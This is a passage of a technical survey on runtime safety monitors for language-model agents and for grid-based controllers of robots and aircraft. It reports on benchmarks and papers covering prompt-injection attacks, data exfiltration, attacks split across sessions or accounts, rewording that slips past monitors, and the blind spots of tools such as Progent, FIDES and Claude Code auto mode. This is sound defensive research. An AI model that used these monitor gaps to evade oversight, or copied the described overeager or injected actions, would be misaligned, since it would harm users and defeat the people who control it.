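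These fields would help with most of the gaps in the opening table, though not with the meaning of free text. The list also has no separate field for an amount, so to enforce the $1,000 limit, a monitor would have to calculate each payment from the states before and after it, for instance from account balances.

### Judging one step or the whole history

The monitors described above apply fixed rules. A language model can also act as the monitor, and several studies from 2026 tested how much a record of earlier steps helps it.

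The cleanest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 35 pairs of steps in which the agent performs the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without. Their monitor is a small model that runs on the phone and checks each action before the agent performs it. It receives the current screen, up to three preceding steps, and a running record of what the user has authorised, what the agent has completed, and any instructions that came from the screen instead of the user. The monitor gets a pair right only if it blocks the unauthorised action and allows the authorised one.

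With the full record, the monitor got 22 pairs right. Without the part that tracks authorisation, it got 7, although it still had the three preceding steps. Deciding each action by coin toss would average about 9. When the researchers replaced the authorisation record with a free-form summary of the history, the monitor got 18 right, so the form in which it stores history also affects its accuracy.

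In the wider test, the record of authorisations also reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. The monitor with the full record correctly blocked 82.8% of the harmful steps and interrupted 20.5% of the harmless runs, compared with 72.8% and 35.7% without any record. With bare action types, catching more attacks had meant more false alarms, because a threshold or a longer keyword list only changes how the monitor treats harmful and harmless calls that share an action type. The record helps the monitor tell those calls apart.

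Giving a monitor the complete history is not always the best way to use that history. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent finds a confidential document, looks up an outside contact and emails them the document. Each step is routine office work, so a monitor that judges the steps separately is unlikely to flag them. The paper compares two monitors, both built on the same small model and trained for the task. One read the raw history before each decision, and the other read short security notes, such as "the document is confidential" and "the recipient works for a possible competitor", which the model updated after every step.

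STAC attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the monitor with the raw history and 8.3% of the time against the one with notes. The agent completed 77.8% of harmless tasks under the first monitor and 94.4% under the second. The test set had at most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks, so the difference in successful attacks is at most three or four cases. In a larger test, with instructions planted in material the agent read, attacks also succeeded less often against the monitor with notes (0.7%, compared with 5.4% for the raw history). The notes helped only after training. Before training, the monitor with notes stopped every attack in the first test but also blocked every harmless task.

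A monitor's performance depends on what it is asked to judge as well as how much history it sees. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Some received only the agent's current message, and others received everything up to that point. Some judged the agent's actions, and others judged the content of the conversation. Each monitor's score was the chance that it rated a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On planted instructions, monitors that judged actions scored 0.99, while those that judged content scored 0.52.

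In attacks where the user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, the action-based monitors scored 0.95, but an alarm anywhere in the transcript counted toward that score. When only alarms between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack counted, every monitor did poorly on the split tasks. A monitor may therefore identify harmful runs quite reliably and still be of little use for blocking them.

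Sun and colleagues also found timing to be the main weakness. After each turn of 1,139 simulated runs, they showed 16 language models the history so far and asked whether to interrupt. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time and named the right risk in 40.74% of the runs. Its score may be somewhat too high because GPT-4o had drafted the labels, which people then checked. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.61% of runs and too late in 0.44%. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

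Some of the early interruptions happened because models reacted to particular words, as a keyword filter does. Smaller models tended to stop a run as soon as a word such as "payment" or "transfer" appeared, even when the transaction was legitimate. Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this moved 115 premature interruptions to the right time, compared with 25 to 27 for each of the open-weight models they report. They take this as evidence that the closed models follow the situation better. But it also means that alarming words had set off those 115 interruptions, so a model can receive the full text of every step and still, in effect, reduce it to an action type.

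A model that judges finished runs well may not judge the next step well, either. *StepGuard* (2026) compares the safety model AgentDoG with the general model it was built from. AgentDoG was better at assessing whole runs but worse at assessing individual actions, which is what a blocking monitor has to do.

### Harm spread over sessions and accounts

A monitor's history usually covers a single conversation, but an agent may leave behind a file, a database entry or a scheduled job that a later session uses without any record of where it came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) reports on 1,890 runs that tested whether an attack could pass from one session to another through saved files. In 44.1% of them, the agent completed both the user's task and the whole attack chain. Clearing the conversation between sessions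 did not remove what was already in the files.

One response is to give the monitor the logs of all sessions at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors that used the same language model. One judged each session separately, another read the full log, and a third read only the 50 or so messages that a ranking program had selected as most unusual. The test had 26 attacks spread over many sessions. In a harder version, a second model reworded the sessions that the session-by-session monitor had flagged, until they passed or the second model ran out of attempts.

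| Input to the model | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, after rewording | False alarms on 14 harmless but suspicious-looking cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| About 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The drop from 26 to 14 follows from the design, since the rewording targeted that monitor. More surprisingly, the model given the full log missed six reworded attacks that the session-by-session monitor caught, even though the log contained everything that monitor received. Azarafrooz's explanation is that a few suspicious sessions no longer stood out among many ordinary ones. The model had enough space for the log, as the longest one filled only about 15% of what it could read. The ranking of the three is tentative because the test used only 26 attacks and models from a single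 company.

Selecting 50 messages is also an abstraction that loses information. In one reworded attack, the attacker kept changing identity between sessions. The model caught this attack from the full log, but the selection missed it because, after the rewording, the messages that revealed the changes no longer looked unusual enough to be included.

Attackers can also divide a task among several user accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against thirty targets that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers had split their operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that combines such evidence automatically. It scores how suspicious each request is, groups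 it with similar requests from other accounts, and passes a group to a language model when enough suspicion has accumulated.

They tested the method on simulated cyberattacks hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. It caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone, when both refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. In one stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, that would be about 400 refusals. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The method also relies on the parts of an attack resembling one another. In early versions, renaming files or describing tasks in different words could split the parts into separate groups and delay the review.

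## What can go wrong between the points of a numerical grid?

The payment monitor's bands divide the possible amounts into three ranges. Monitors for robots, vehicles and aircraft often divide positions and speeds in the same way, usually into the cells of a regular grid. All states in a cell get the same verdict. But positions and speeds vary continuously, so each cell contains infinitely many states, and the designer can't check them one by one. The designer has to either prove something about the whole cell or test a few points and hope that the rest behave the same way.

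### How to compute a shield

A shield is a monitor that restricts an agent to actions it has computed to be safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and would otherwise make some of its errors in dangerous places. In a continuous space, the computation has four steps:

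1. Cut the space into cells, and mark every cell that contains an unsafe state as lost.
2. For each cell and each action, work out all the cells that the system could be in when the agent next has to choose.
3. Treat the agent and its environment as opponents in a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks the worst cell that the action can lead to. If every action in a cell could lead to a lost cell, mark that cell as lost too. Repeat until nothing changes.
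4. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a lost cell.

The result is the largest set *S* of cells that satisfies

*S* = *S*₀ ∩ {*C* : for some action *a*, every *C*′ with *C* →ₐ *C*′ is in *S*}

where *S*₀ contains the cells with no unsafe states, and *C* →ₐ *C*′ means that action *a* can take at least one state in *C* to some state in *C*′.

Step 3 makes the shield look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut when the level is above 93 litres.

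Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. In both cases, their proof assumes that the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If the environment does something else, the safety game used to construct the shield counts this as a win for the shield, so the guarantee no longer covers what happens next.

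Recent work on shields often starts from a state space that is already divided into cells. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call a shield sound if it permits only actions that keep the agent in states from which it can stay safe forever. They study what happens when the states contain positions but not speeds. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but cannot avoid a crash if it is moving fast towards the wall, so a cell that records only position can contain both safe and unsafe situations. Their shield recovers speed and acceleration from the last few positions, and they prove how many positions it has to remember. The proof covers the finite game but not the step from a real road to a finite list of positions.

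### One action in one cell

That step can fail in a simple case. Suppose a robot on a platform must not pass the edge, which is at position 0. It can stay still or move 2.4 m towards the edge. One of the shield's cells covers positions from 2 m to 3 m.

From the midpoint, 2.5 m, the move ends at 0.1 m, which is still on the platform. A program that tests only the midpoint therefore treats the move as leading to the cell from 0 to 1 m, where the robot can safely stay, and allows it. But the robot goes over the edge if it starts anywhere below 2.4 m, which is 40% of the cell.

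A sound shield checks every position in the cell. From these positions, the move can end anywhere from 0.4 m beyond the edge to 0.6 m before it, so the shield forbids the move throughout the cell. This also blocks the move for a robot at 2.9 m, which would have stopped safely 0.5 m from the edge.

Testing both ends of the cell would have revealed this problem, because 2 m is the worst starting point, but it can miss others. Suppose the robot moves only 1.8 m, but a wet patch between 2.1 m and 2.3 m makes it slide a metre further if it starts there. Tests from 2 m, 2.5 m and 3 m all end safely on the platform, but a robot that starts at 2.2 m ends up 0.6 m beyond the edge. It would take five evenly spaced tests to find the patch.

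### A shield built from samples

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) built shields by testing evenly spaced points in each cell. They did this because the exact calculation in step 2 is very slow even for simple systems, and for some nonlinear ones no algorithm can do it.

Sampling under-approximates the transitions, because it misses any that start only from points that weren't sampled. In step 3, the environment then has fewer replies than in reality, so a cell can be classed as safe in the game when it isn't. A guarantee requires an over-approximation instead.

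The main example is a bouncing ball that loses some speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. The agent must never let the ball come to rest. The grid covers the ball's height and velocity, so two sample points per dimension give four per cell, and four per dimension give sixteen.

The researchers tested each shield in up to a million episodes in which an agent chose actions at random and the shield corrected them. They also built shields with JuliaReach, a program that over-approximates the reachable states.

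| Cell size | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no violation found |
| 0.01 | 2 samples per dimension | 16 min 49 s | no violation found |
| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | no violation found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, coarser time steps | 24 h 30 min | could not show that the starting state is safe |
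| 0.01 | JuliaReach, finer time steps | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The gap matters in practice, since the ball in the first row came to rest under a shield that was supposed to prevent it. Closing the gap raised the computation time from 19 minutes to 41 hours (last row), for a system with only two dimensions and simple equations of motion. At the larger cell size, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy existed.

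Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent because a trained one might have learned to avoid danger by itself, which would have left the shield largely untested. A random agent keeps proposing bad actions that the shield has to block, but it runs into a gap in the shield only by chance. A million episodes without a violation imply, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about five in a million would go wrong with this agent. This bound does not cover an agent that steers towards the gap.

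A shield can also pass this test even if the calculation behind it was wrong. For an electrical converter that must keep its output close to 15 volts, the researchers used a coarse grid with two samples per dimension and obtained a shield that had no violations. When they took three or four samples per dimension on the same grid, they found no strategy that was guaranteed to be safe, even from the starting state. The first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions. It may still have been safe, since coarse cells make the game harder than the real task, but the game was no longer evidence of that.

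### Aircraft warnings and the points between

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, also relies on a grid. It advises pilots instead of overruling them, so it is not a shield. Its advice comes from a score table with two parts, one with 698,819 points and the other with 38,053,125. For a situation between grid points, the system interpolates by taking a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points.

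In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared this table with advice they could prove safe. For each possible instruction, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid the other aircraft. Avoiding it means never coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The proof treats motion as continuous and uses no grid. It assumes that neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity, and the pilot responds in a specified way.

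The researchers then checked the table's advice at all 648.6 billion combinations of grid values. They looked for counterexamples, which are points where the table's advice is not provably safe but some other advice would be. They found 15.2 billion (2.3%) with a three-second delay before the pilot responds, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) with no delay. The remaining 97.7% or so include points where no available advice could be proved safe, so they cannot all be counted as safe.

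Some counterexamples are false alarms because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X often corrects its instruction later. Others exposed real faults. In one, an aircraft was climbing towards another that was descending, and the two would have passed each other's altitude safely, but the table's advice not to climb put them on a collision course. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it.

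All these counterexamples lie at grid points. They show that the table contains bad advice, but they are not evidence of extra hazards between the points, which Jeannin and colleagues had not yet checked. They explain why good advice at the corners of a cell would not settle the matter. In the following invented example with two neighbouring grid points, the system picks the advice with the highest score:

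| Advice | Score at the left point | Score halfway | Score at the right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| No action needed | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system recommends climbing at the left point and descending at the right one. Halfway between them it recommends doing nothing, which is not the best advice at either point. Checking only the two grid points would not test whether doing nothing is safe at the halfway point. If the same advice is best at every corner of a cell, interpolation will also recommend that advice everywhere inside the cell.

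Jeannin and colleagues proposed flagging any cell where the same advice could be both recommended and unsafe, even if at different places in the cell, and then examining the flagged cells. They also suggested that the aircraft could check each recommendation against their safety formulas during flight and replace it if it failed. The formulas apply to any position, on or off the grid, so the grid would then affect only the quality of the advice, and safety would depend on the formulas and their assumptions.

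Two years later, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* that a full proof would need guarantees for the points outside the table, which still had to be developed. But they gave up on a full proof because the developers were not going to resolve all the counterexamples at the grid points. Kouskoulas and colleagues instead examined 589,560 points for encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X, and found 29,295 counterexamples. When they simulated these with the full system, 3,301 ended with the aircraft too close together.

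In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined a neural network that replaces the large table in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They first analysed a simplified system with rounded states. When they could not prove it safe, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur without rounding, which proves that the original system is unsafe.

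### Sound grids and their limits

Rigorous methods for grids exist, but many tools don't use them. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) note in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that standard grid solvers for a widely used kind of safety analysis generally ignore the error the grid introduces. The solvers' results become exact only as the cell size approaches zero, so at any actual cell size they may classify an unsafe state as safe.

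Tabbara and colleagues also simulate from the centre of each cell, but they add a margin to the result:

margin = *L* × half the width of the cell

Here *L* is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one step can increase the distance between two states. On the dry platform, two robots half a metre apart are still half a metre apart after the same move, so *L* is 1 and the margin is 0.5 m. The simulation from 2.5 m ends at 0.1 m, and adding the margin on each side gives a range of −0.4 m to 0.6 m. This range is exact, and the shield correctly forbids the move.

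With a finite set of actions, the method can sort cells into safe, lost and undecided, then split the undecided ones further. Tabbara and colleagues tested it on five systems with up to five dimensions. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions, since halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 32 in five.

The margin also requires a known, finite *L*. The wet patch has no finite *L*, because two robots a millimetre apart, one on the patch and one just off it, end up about a metre apart. The bouncing ball has the same problem at a height of 4 m, where hits suddenly start to affect the ball.

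Sampling is still used for systems with such jumps. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the earlier sampling method but, according to the paper, still under-approximates the transitions. The paper's tests of the tool's shields on four systems found no unsafe run in 10,000 trials. At 99% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one unsafe run in 1,900.

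The tool's settings can also cause it to miss hazards. A user may leave a variable out of the grid to save time, and the tool then gives it the same value in every simulation. If a user left out a robot's speed and the default was zero, every simulation would start with the robot standing still. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. Users can also declare that leaving the area covered by the grid is always safe, whereas Tabbara and colleagues count it as a failure.

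Other recent papers still give a proof, but one that covers less. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) constructs a region for each starting cell that contains every path from that cell. The method often leaves large cells undecided, and using small cells requires many slow calculations. The proof applies to a learned substitute for the camera-guided system, so it doesn't cover any difference between the two. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield is sound for a finite abstraction that someone has to supply. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses samples to certify a grid-based shield, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

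A monitor can also miss hazards that arise between checks. If it checks a robot every half second, a robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 1.5 metres before the next check. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes how, before the monitor next reacts, a system can pass from a safe state to one from which no action can save it. Engineers often respond by making the monitor intervene earlier, with a safety margin chosen by rule of thumb. The paper instead calculates how far the system could travel in one interval and enlarges the forbidden region accordingly, so that the monitor always has at least one chance to intervene.

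## How do current monitors for language-model agents simplify actions, and what does each guarantee?

A grid monitor can add a safety margin because it can measure the distance between two positions. Tool calls have no useful measure of distance, since a payment to Acme and a payment to a thief may differ by one digit of an account number. People who design monitors for language-model agents therefore choose by hand which facts to keep. A monitor may receive the arguments of each call, the order of calls, labels for where data came from, or a shortened transcript for a second language model to judge.

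### Rules about a single call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, some conditions and a response. In one example, the system pauses and asks the user when the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the language model to reconsider.

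The conditions are short programs that return true or false, and they determine which actions share a bin. The condition `is_to_family_member` puts every transfer to a relative into one bin, whether the amount is $10 or $10,000. An incomplete condition can block safe actions or miss hazards, depending on whether it lists what is allowed or what is forbidden. A rule for a household robot allows pouring only onto listed objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, so the robot fails to water any plant missing from the list. For coding agents, the paper suggests looking for deletion commands such as `rm`. The rule misses a hazard if the search omits a way to delete files, and Python has several besides `rm`.

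AgentSpec has no proof that its rules catch a given class of hazards. It checks the rules before an action, after the result arrives, and when the agent finishes, but which hazards it catches depends on the rules. Wang and colleagues tested it with 750 risky programming requests of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules fired on 333 of them. In two categories they never fired, because the code did not contain the flaw the request had asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules fired in 91% of cases. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let them run.

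The researchers wrote these rules from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not that a user would have thought of them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, given a tenth of the cases, they caught 87.26% of the remaining risky code. In household tasks, the hand-written rules stopped every hazardous instruction, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

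Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses rules about a tool's name and arguments, but its default is stricter, since it blocks every call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the list says to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. Progent allows `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks that call if the agent attempts it. The Slack rule doesn't restrict the message's text, so Progent treats all messages to that account alike.

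A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since a planted instruction could fool that model too, a solver compares the old rules with the new ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent adopts new rules *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. However, initial rules that are too broad may stay that way. The guarantee assumes an honest user and covers only calls that pass through Progent. In one version, which needs no changes to the agent's code, the agent's built-in tools bypass Progent.

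Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little effect on task completion, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. But in both tests the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore restricted nothing, and the low rates reflect how well the language model chose its rules. When the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole AgentDojo run, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

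In the same tests, one rival defence had a language model pick the tools that a task needs and removed the others, without considering their arguments. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only ban a tool or allow it for every recipient.

Attacks that stay within the task's permissions remain possible, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that rules on tool calls don't prevent attacks on the agent's written answers. Progent's rules also don't keep a running total, so they can't enforce the daily payment limit.

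### Rules about the order of calls

A shop's agent should open an order only after it has identified the customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule with a simulated customer who asked to return a camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that checks actions against written policies, fetched the order without identifying the customer. The paper's own system, Agent-C, blocks that call unless an earlier call looked up the user by email and returned the order's owner.

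Agent-C keeps a trace that records each call's tool, arguments and result, along with selected facts about the tools' state just before the call. When the agent proposes a new call, a solver checks whether the trace with that call added could still be completed without breaking the rules. If the solver finds no such completion, or can't decide, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call Agent-C allows.

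This guarantee is weaker for rules about the future. Under the rule "close every file you open", the agent may always open a file, because it could still close it later. If the agent stops without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the theorem about completed runs doesn't apply. Schneider's refund example had the same problem.

The proof also assumes that the developers' functions return the tools' correct state and that no other process changes that state. It covers only the formula, which may differ from the policy. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". The formula treats the customer's gift card and a stranger's the same, so a refund to the stranger's card would pass unless the refund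 tool checks who owns it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and on 34 added tasks in which the user tries to break the policy. Agent-C raised compliance to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5 without a monitor. Open-weight models averaged 37.79% without a monitor and 82.27% with AgentSpec, whose rules, according to the paper, cannot refer to the tools' state. The theorem nearly guarantees the perfect score, because the researchers encoded the benchmark's own policies as the rules.

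With the monitor, task completion rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. An agent gets another attempt after a refusal, and the measure counts only tasks completed without breaking the policy. So a monitor with precise rules doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

### When a language model supplies the facts

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a monitor that rewrites the rule itself as the run proceeds. Take the rule "do not ship the product until the customer has paid". After each step, the monitor replaces the rule with whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy:

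remaining rule = paid ∨ (¬shipped ∧ original rule)

Here "paid" and "shipped" are true or false according to what happened at that step.

| What happened at this step | Remaining rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Do not ship until the customer has paid | undecided |
| The customer paid | True | satisfied for good |
| The agent shipped, but the customer had not paid | False | violated for good |

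An advantage of this method is that people can read the remaining rule, and the system can add it to the agent's instructions as a reminder. But the agent and the customer communicate in ordinary language, so a component that Alamdari and colleagues call the labeller has to decide whether "paid" is true. In their main tests, the labeller is a language model.

Their soundness theorem assumes that the labeller never assigns a wrong fact or omits a relevant one. Suppose the customer writes "I'll pay tomorrow" and the labeller marks this as "paid". The remaining rule becomes "True", so the monitor will never flag shipping as a violation, even if every later label is correct. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee now covers only the labels, not the run itself.

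Long runs give the labeller many chances to make such an error. If each label has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 labels in a run are correct is about 37%. Most errors would do no harm, but the monitor can't distinguish those from the harmful ones. A language model may also label the same event differently each time. If it does, the abstraction isn't a fixed function, and nobody can list which events get each label.

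A weaker assumption would be enough to avoid misses. For the shipping rule, the labeller must never overlook a shipment or invent a payment. It may invent shipments or overlook payments, because those errors cause only false alarms. If another rule forbids asking a customer for money after payment, overlooking a payment can cause a miss, so that rule needs a separate "paid" label that may invent payments but never overlooks one. It would still be hard to show that a language model makes only the permitted errors.

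Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from agents in three text-based simulations, which involved truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the formal monitor, found violations at least as accurately as much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged the logs directly. Giving the larger models correct labels didn't reliably improve their accuracy, so their main difficulty seems to be keeping track of events over time.

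A simpler test, in which models had to say whether event B ever followed event A in an artificial log, supports this explanation. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and dropped nearly to chance at longer gaps. The strongest models could answer this simple question but declined in the same way on more complex ones. The formal monitor makes no such mistakes if its labels are correct. However, the reference answers for the simulations came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so those results don't show whether the rules described the right behaviour.

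### Labels that follow the data

A rule can ask whether an account number appeared earlier in the trace, but an attacker may have put it there. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data at its source and carries them along. One label records confidentiality, with public below confidential. The other records integrity, with trusted below untrusted. Data made from several inputs takes the more restrictive value of each:

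label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)

where ⊔ means "the more restrictive of the two". Two labels with two values each give four combinations, so this is a very coarse abstraction. All untrusted public text in the world falls into one bin.

The labels over-approximate which data influenced a call. A language model reads the whole conversation before it proposes a call, and nobody can say which sentences affected the result, so a sound monitor has to treat the whole conversation as input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduces a system called FIDES, starts from a basic design that does this. According to the paper, the design's main weakness is that as soon as a tool returns untrusted or confidential data, the whole conversation takes on that label and the agent loses access to some of its tools.

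Suppose payments require a trusted conversation and outgoing emails require a public one. The user asks the agent to check that the payroll file is complete, read the caterer's latest email, pay Acme $390, and tell the caterer that someone will collect the food at noon.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public | |
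| The agent reads the payroll file | trusted, confidential | trusted, confidential | allowed |
| It reads the caterer's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, confidential | allowed |
| It tries to pay Acme $390 | | untrusted, confidential | blocked |
| It tries to email the caterer "noon" | | untrusted, confidential | blocked |

Both blocked calls are harmless, because the payee, the amount and the time all came from the user. The labels never become less restrictive on their own, so the agent can't make payments or send emails for the rest of the conversation.

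FIDES reduces this problem by hiding some results from the model. If a result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and tells the model only that the variable exists. In the example, the payroll file and the caterer's email would both go into variables, so the conversation would stay trusted and public, and both calls would succeed. This doesn't help when the next step depends on the hidden text. If the user had said "pay whatever the caterer asks for", the amount would have to come from the untrusted email. FIDES can let the model inspect a variable and answer in a restricted format, but it still tracks the labels through that step.

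CaMeL, another system from 2025, derives its plan from the user's request alone and writes it as a program in a restricted form of Python. Untrusted text can supply values to the program but can't add steps to it. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system also checks where the data in each tool call came from before running the call. This design has trouble with a request like the earlier one about Alice's to-do list, because the steps are in the email and the plan must be written before the email is read.

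CaMeL's original paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL also requires changes to the agent's internal architecture, and that someone has to label every data source before FIDES can run.

Even correct labels leave many hazards uncovered. They can't enforce the daily payment limit, because they mark values from the user's request as trusted, whatever the amount. An agent can also delete the wrong file or give bad medical advice using only trusted data. Labels also don't help if an attacker can write to a source that the company trusts.

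Information can also leak through the path a program takes. Suppose a program stops with an error if a salary is above $100,000, and otherwise sends a routine email. Whether the email arrives reveals something about the salary, even though the email contains no confidential data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python's use of errors to control a program makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a more restricted language.

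### Language models that judge a shortened transcript

The most widely used of these monitors are probably the ones built into coding agents, and they come with no formal guarantee. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that replaces the person who would otherwise approve risky actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it removes the results of tool calls because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

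The two banking runs described earlier are indistinguishable in this view, because it omits the results that would show where the account number came from. Anthropic acknowledges this loss and addresses it by asking what the user authorised and treating everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. If the user never named the account, the classifier should block both payments. FIDES and CaMeL keep the origin of a value and discard most of its content, whereas auto mode does roughly the reverse.

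Anthropic also tested giving the classifier different amounts of text. As in the cross-session tests, more text could lead to worse judgments. The classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

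The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The abstraction did not cause these misses, because a better classifier could have caught them from the same transcript.

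Other gaps come from actions that never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit anything inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect and undo such edits. It therefore treats a corrected typo and a changed deployment setting alike. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them file edits of this kind. The scenarios are much harder than ordinary use, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but it shows that the unreviewed edits include dangerous actions as well as harmless ones.

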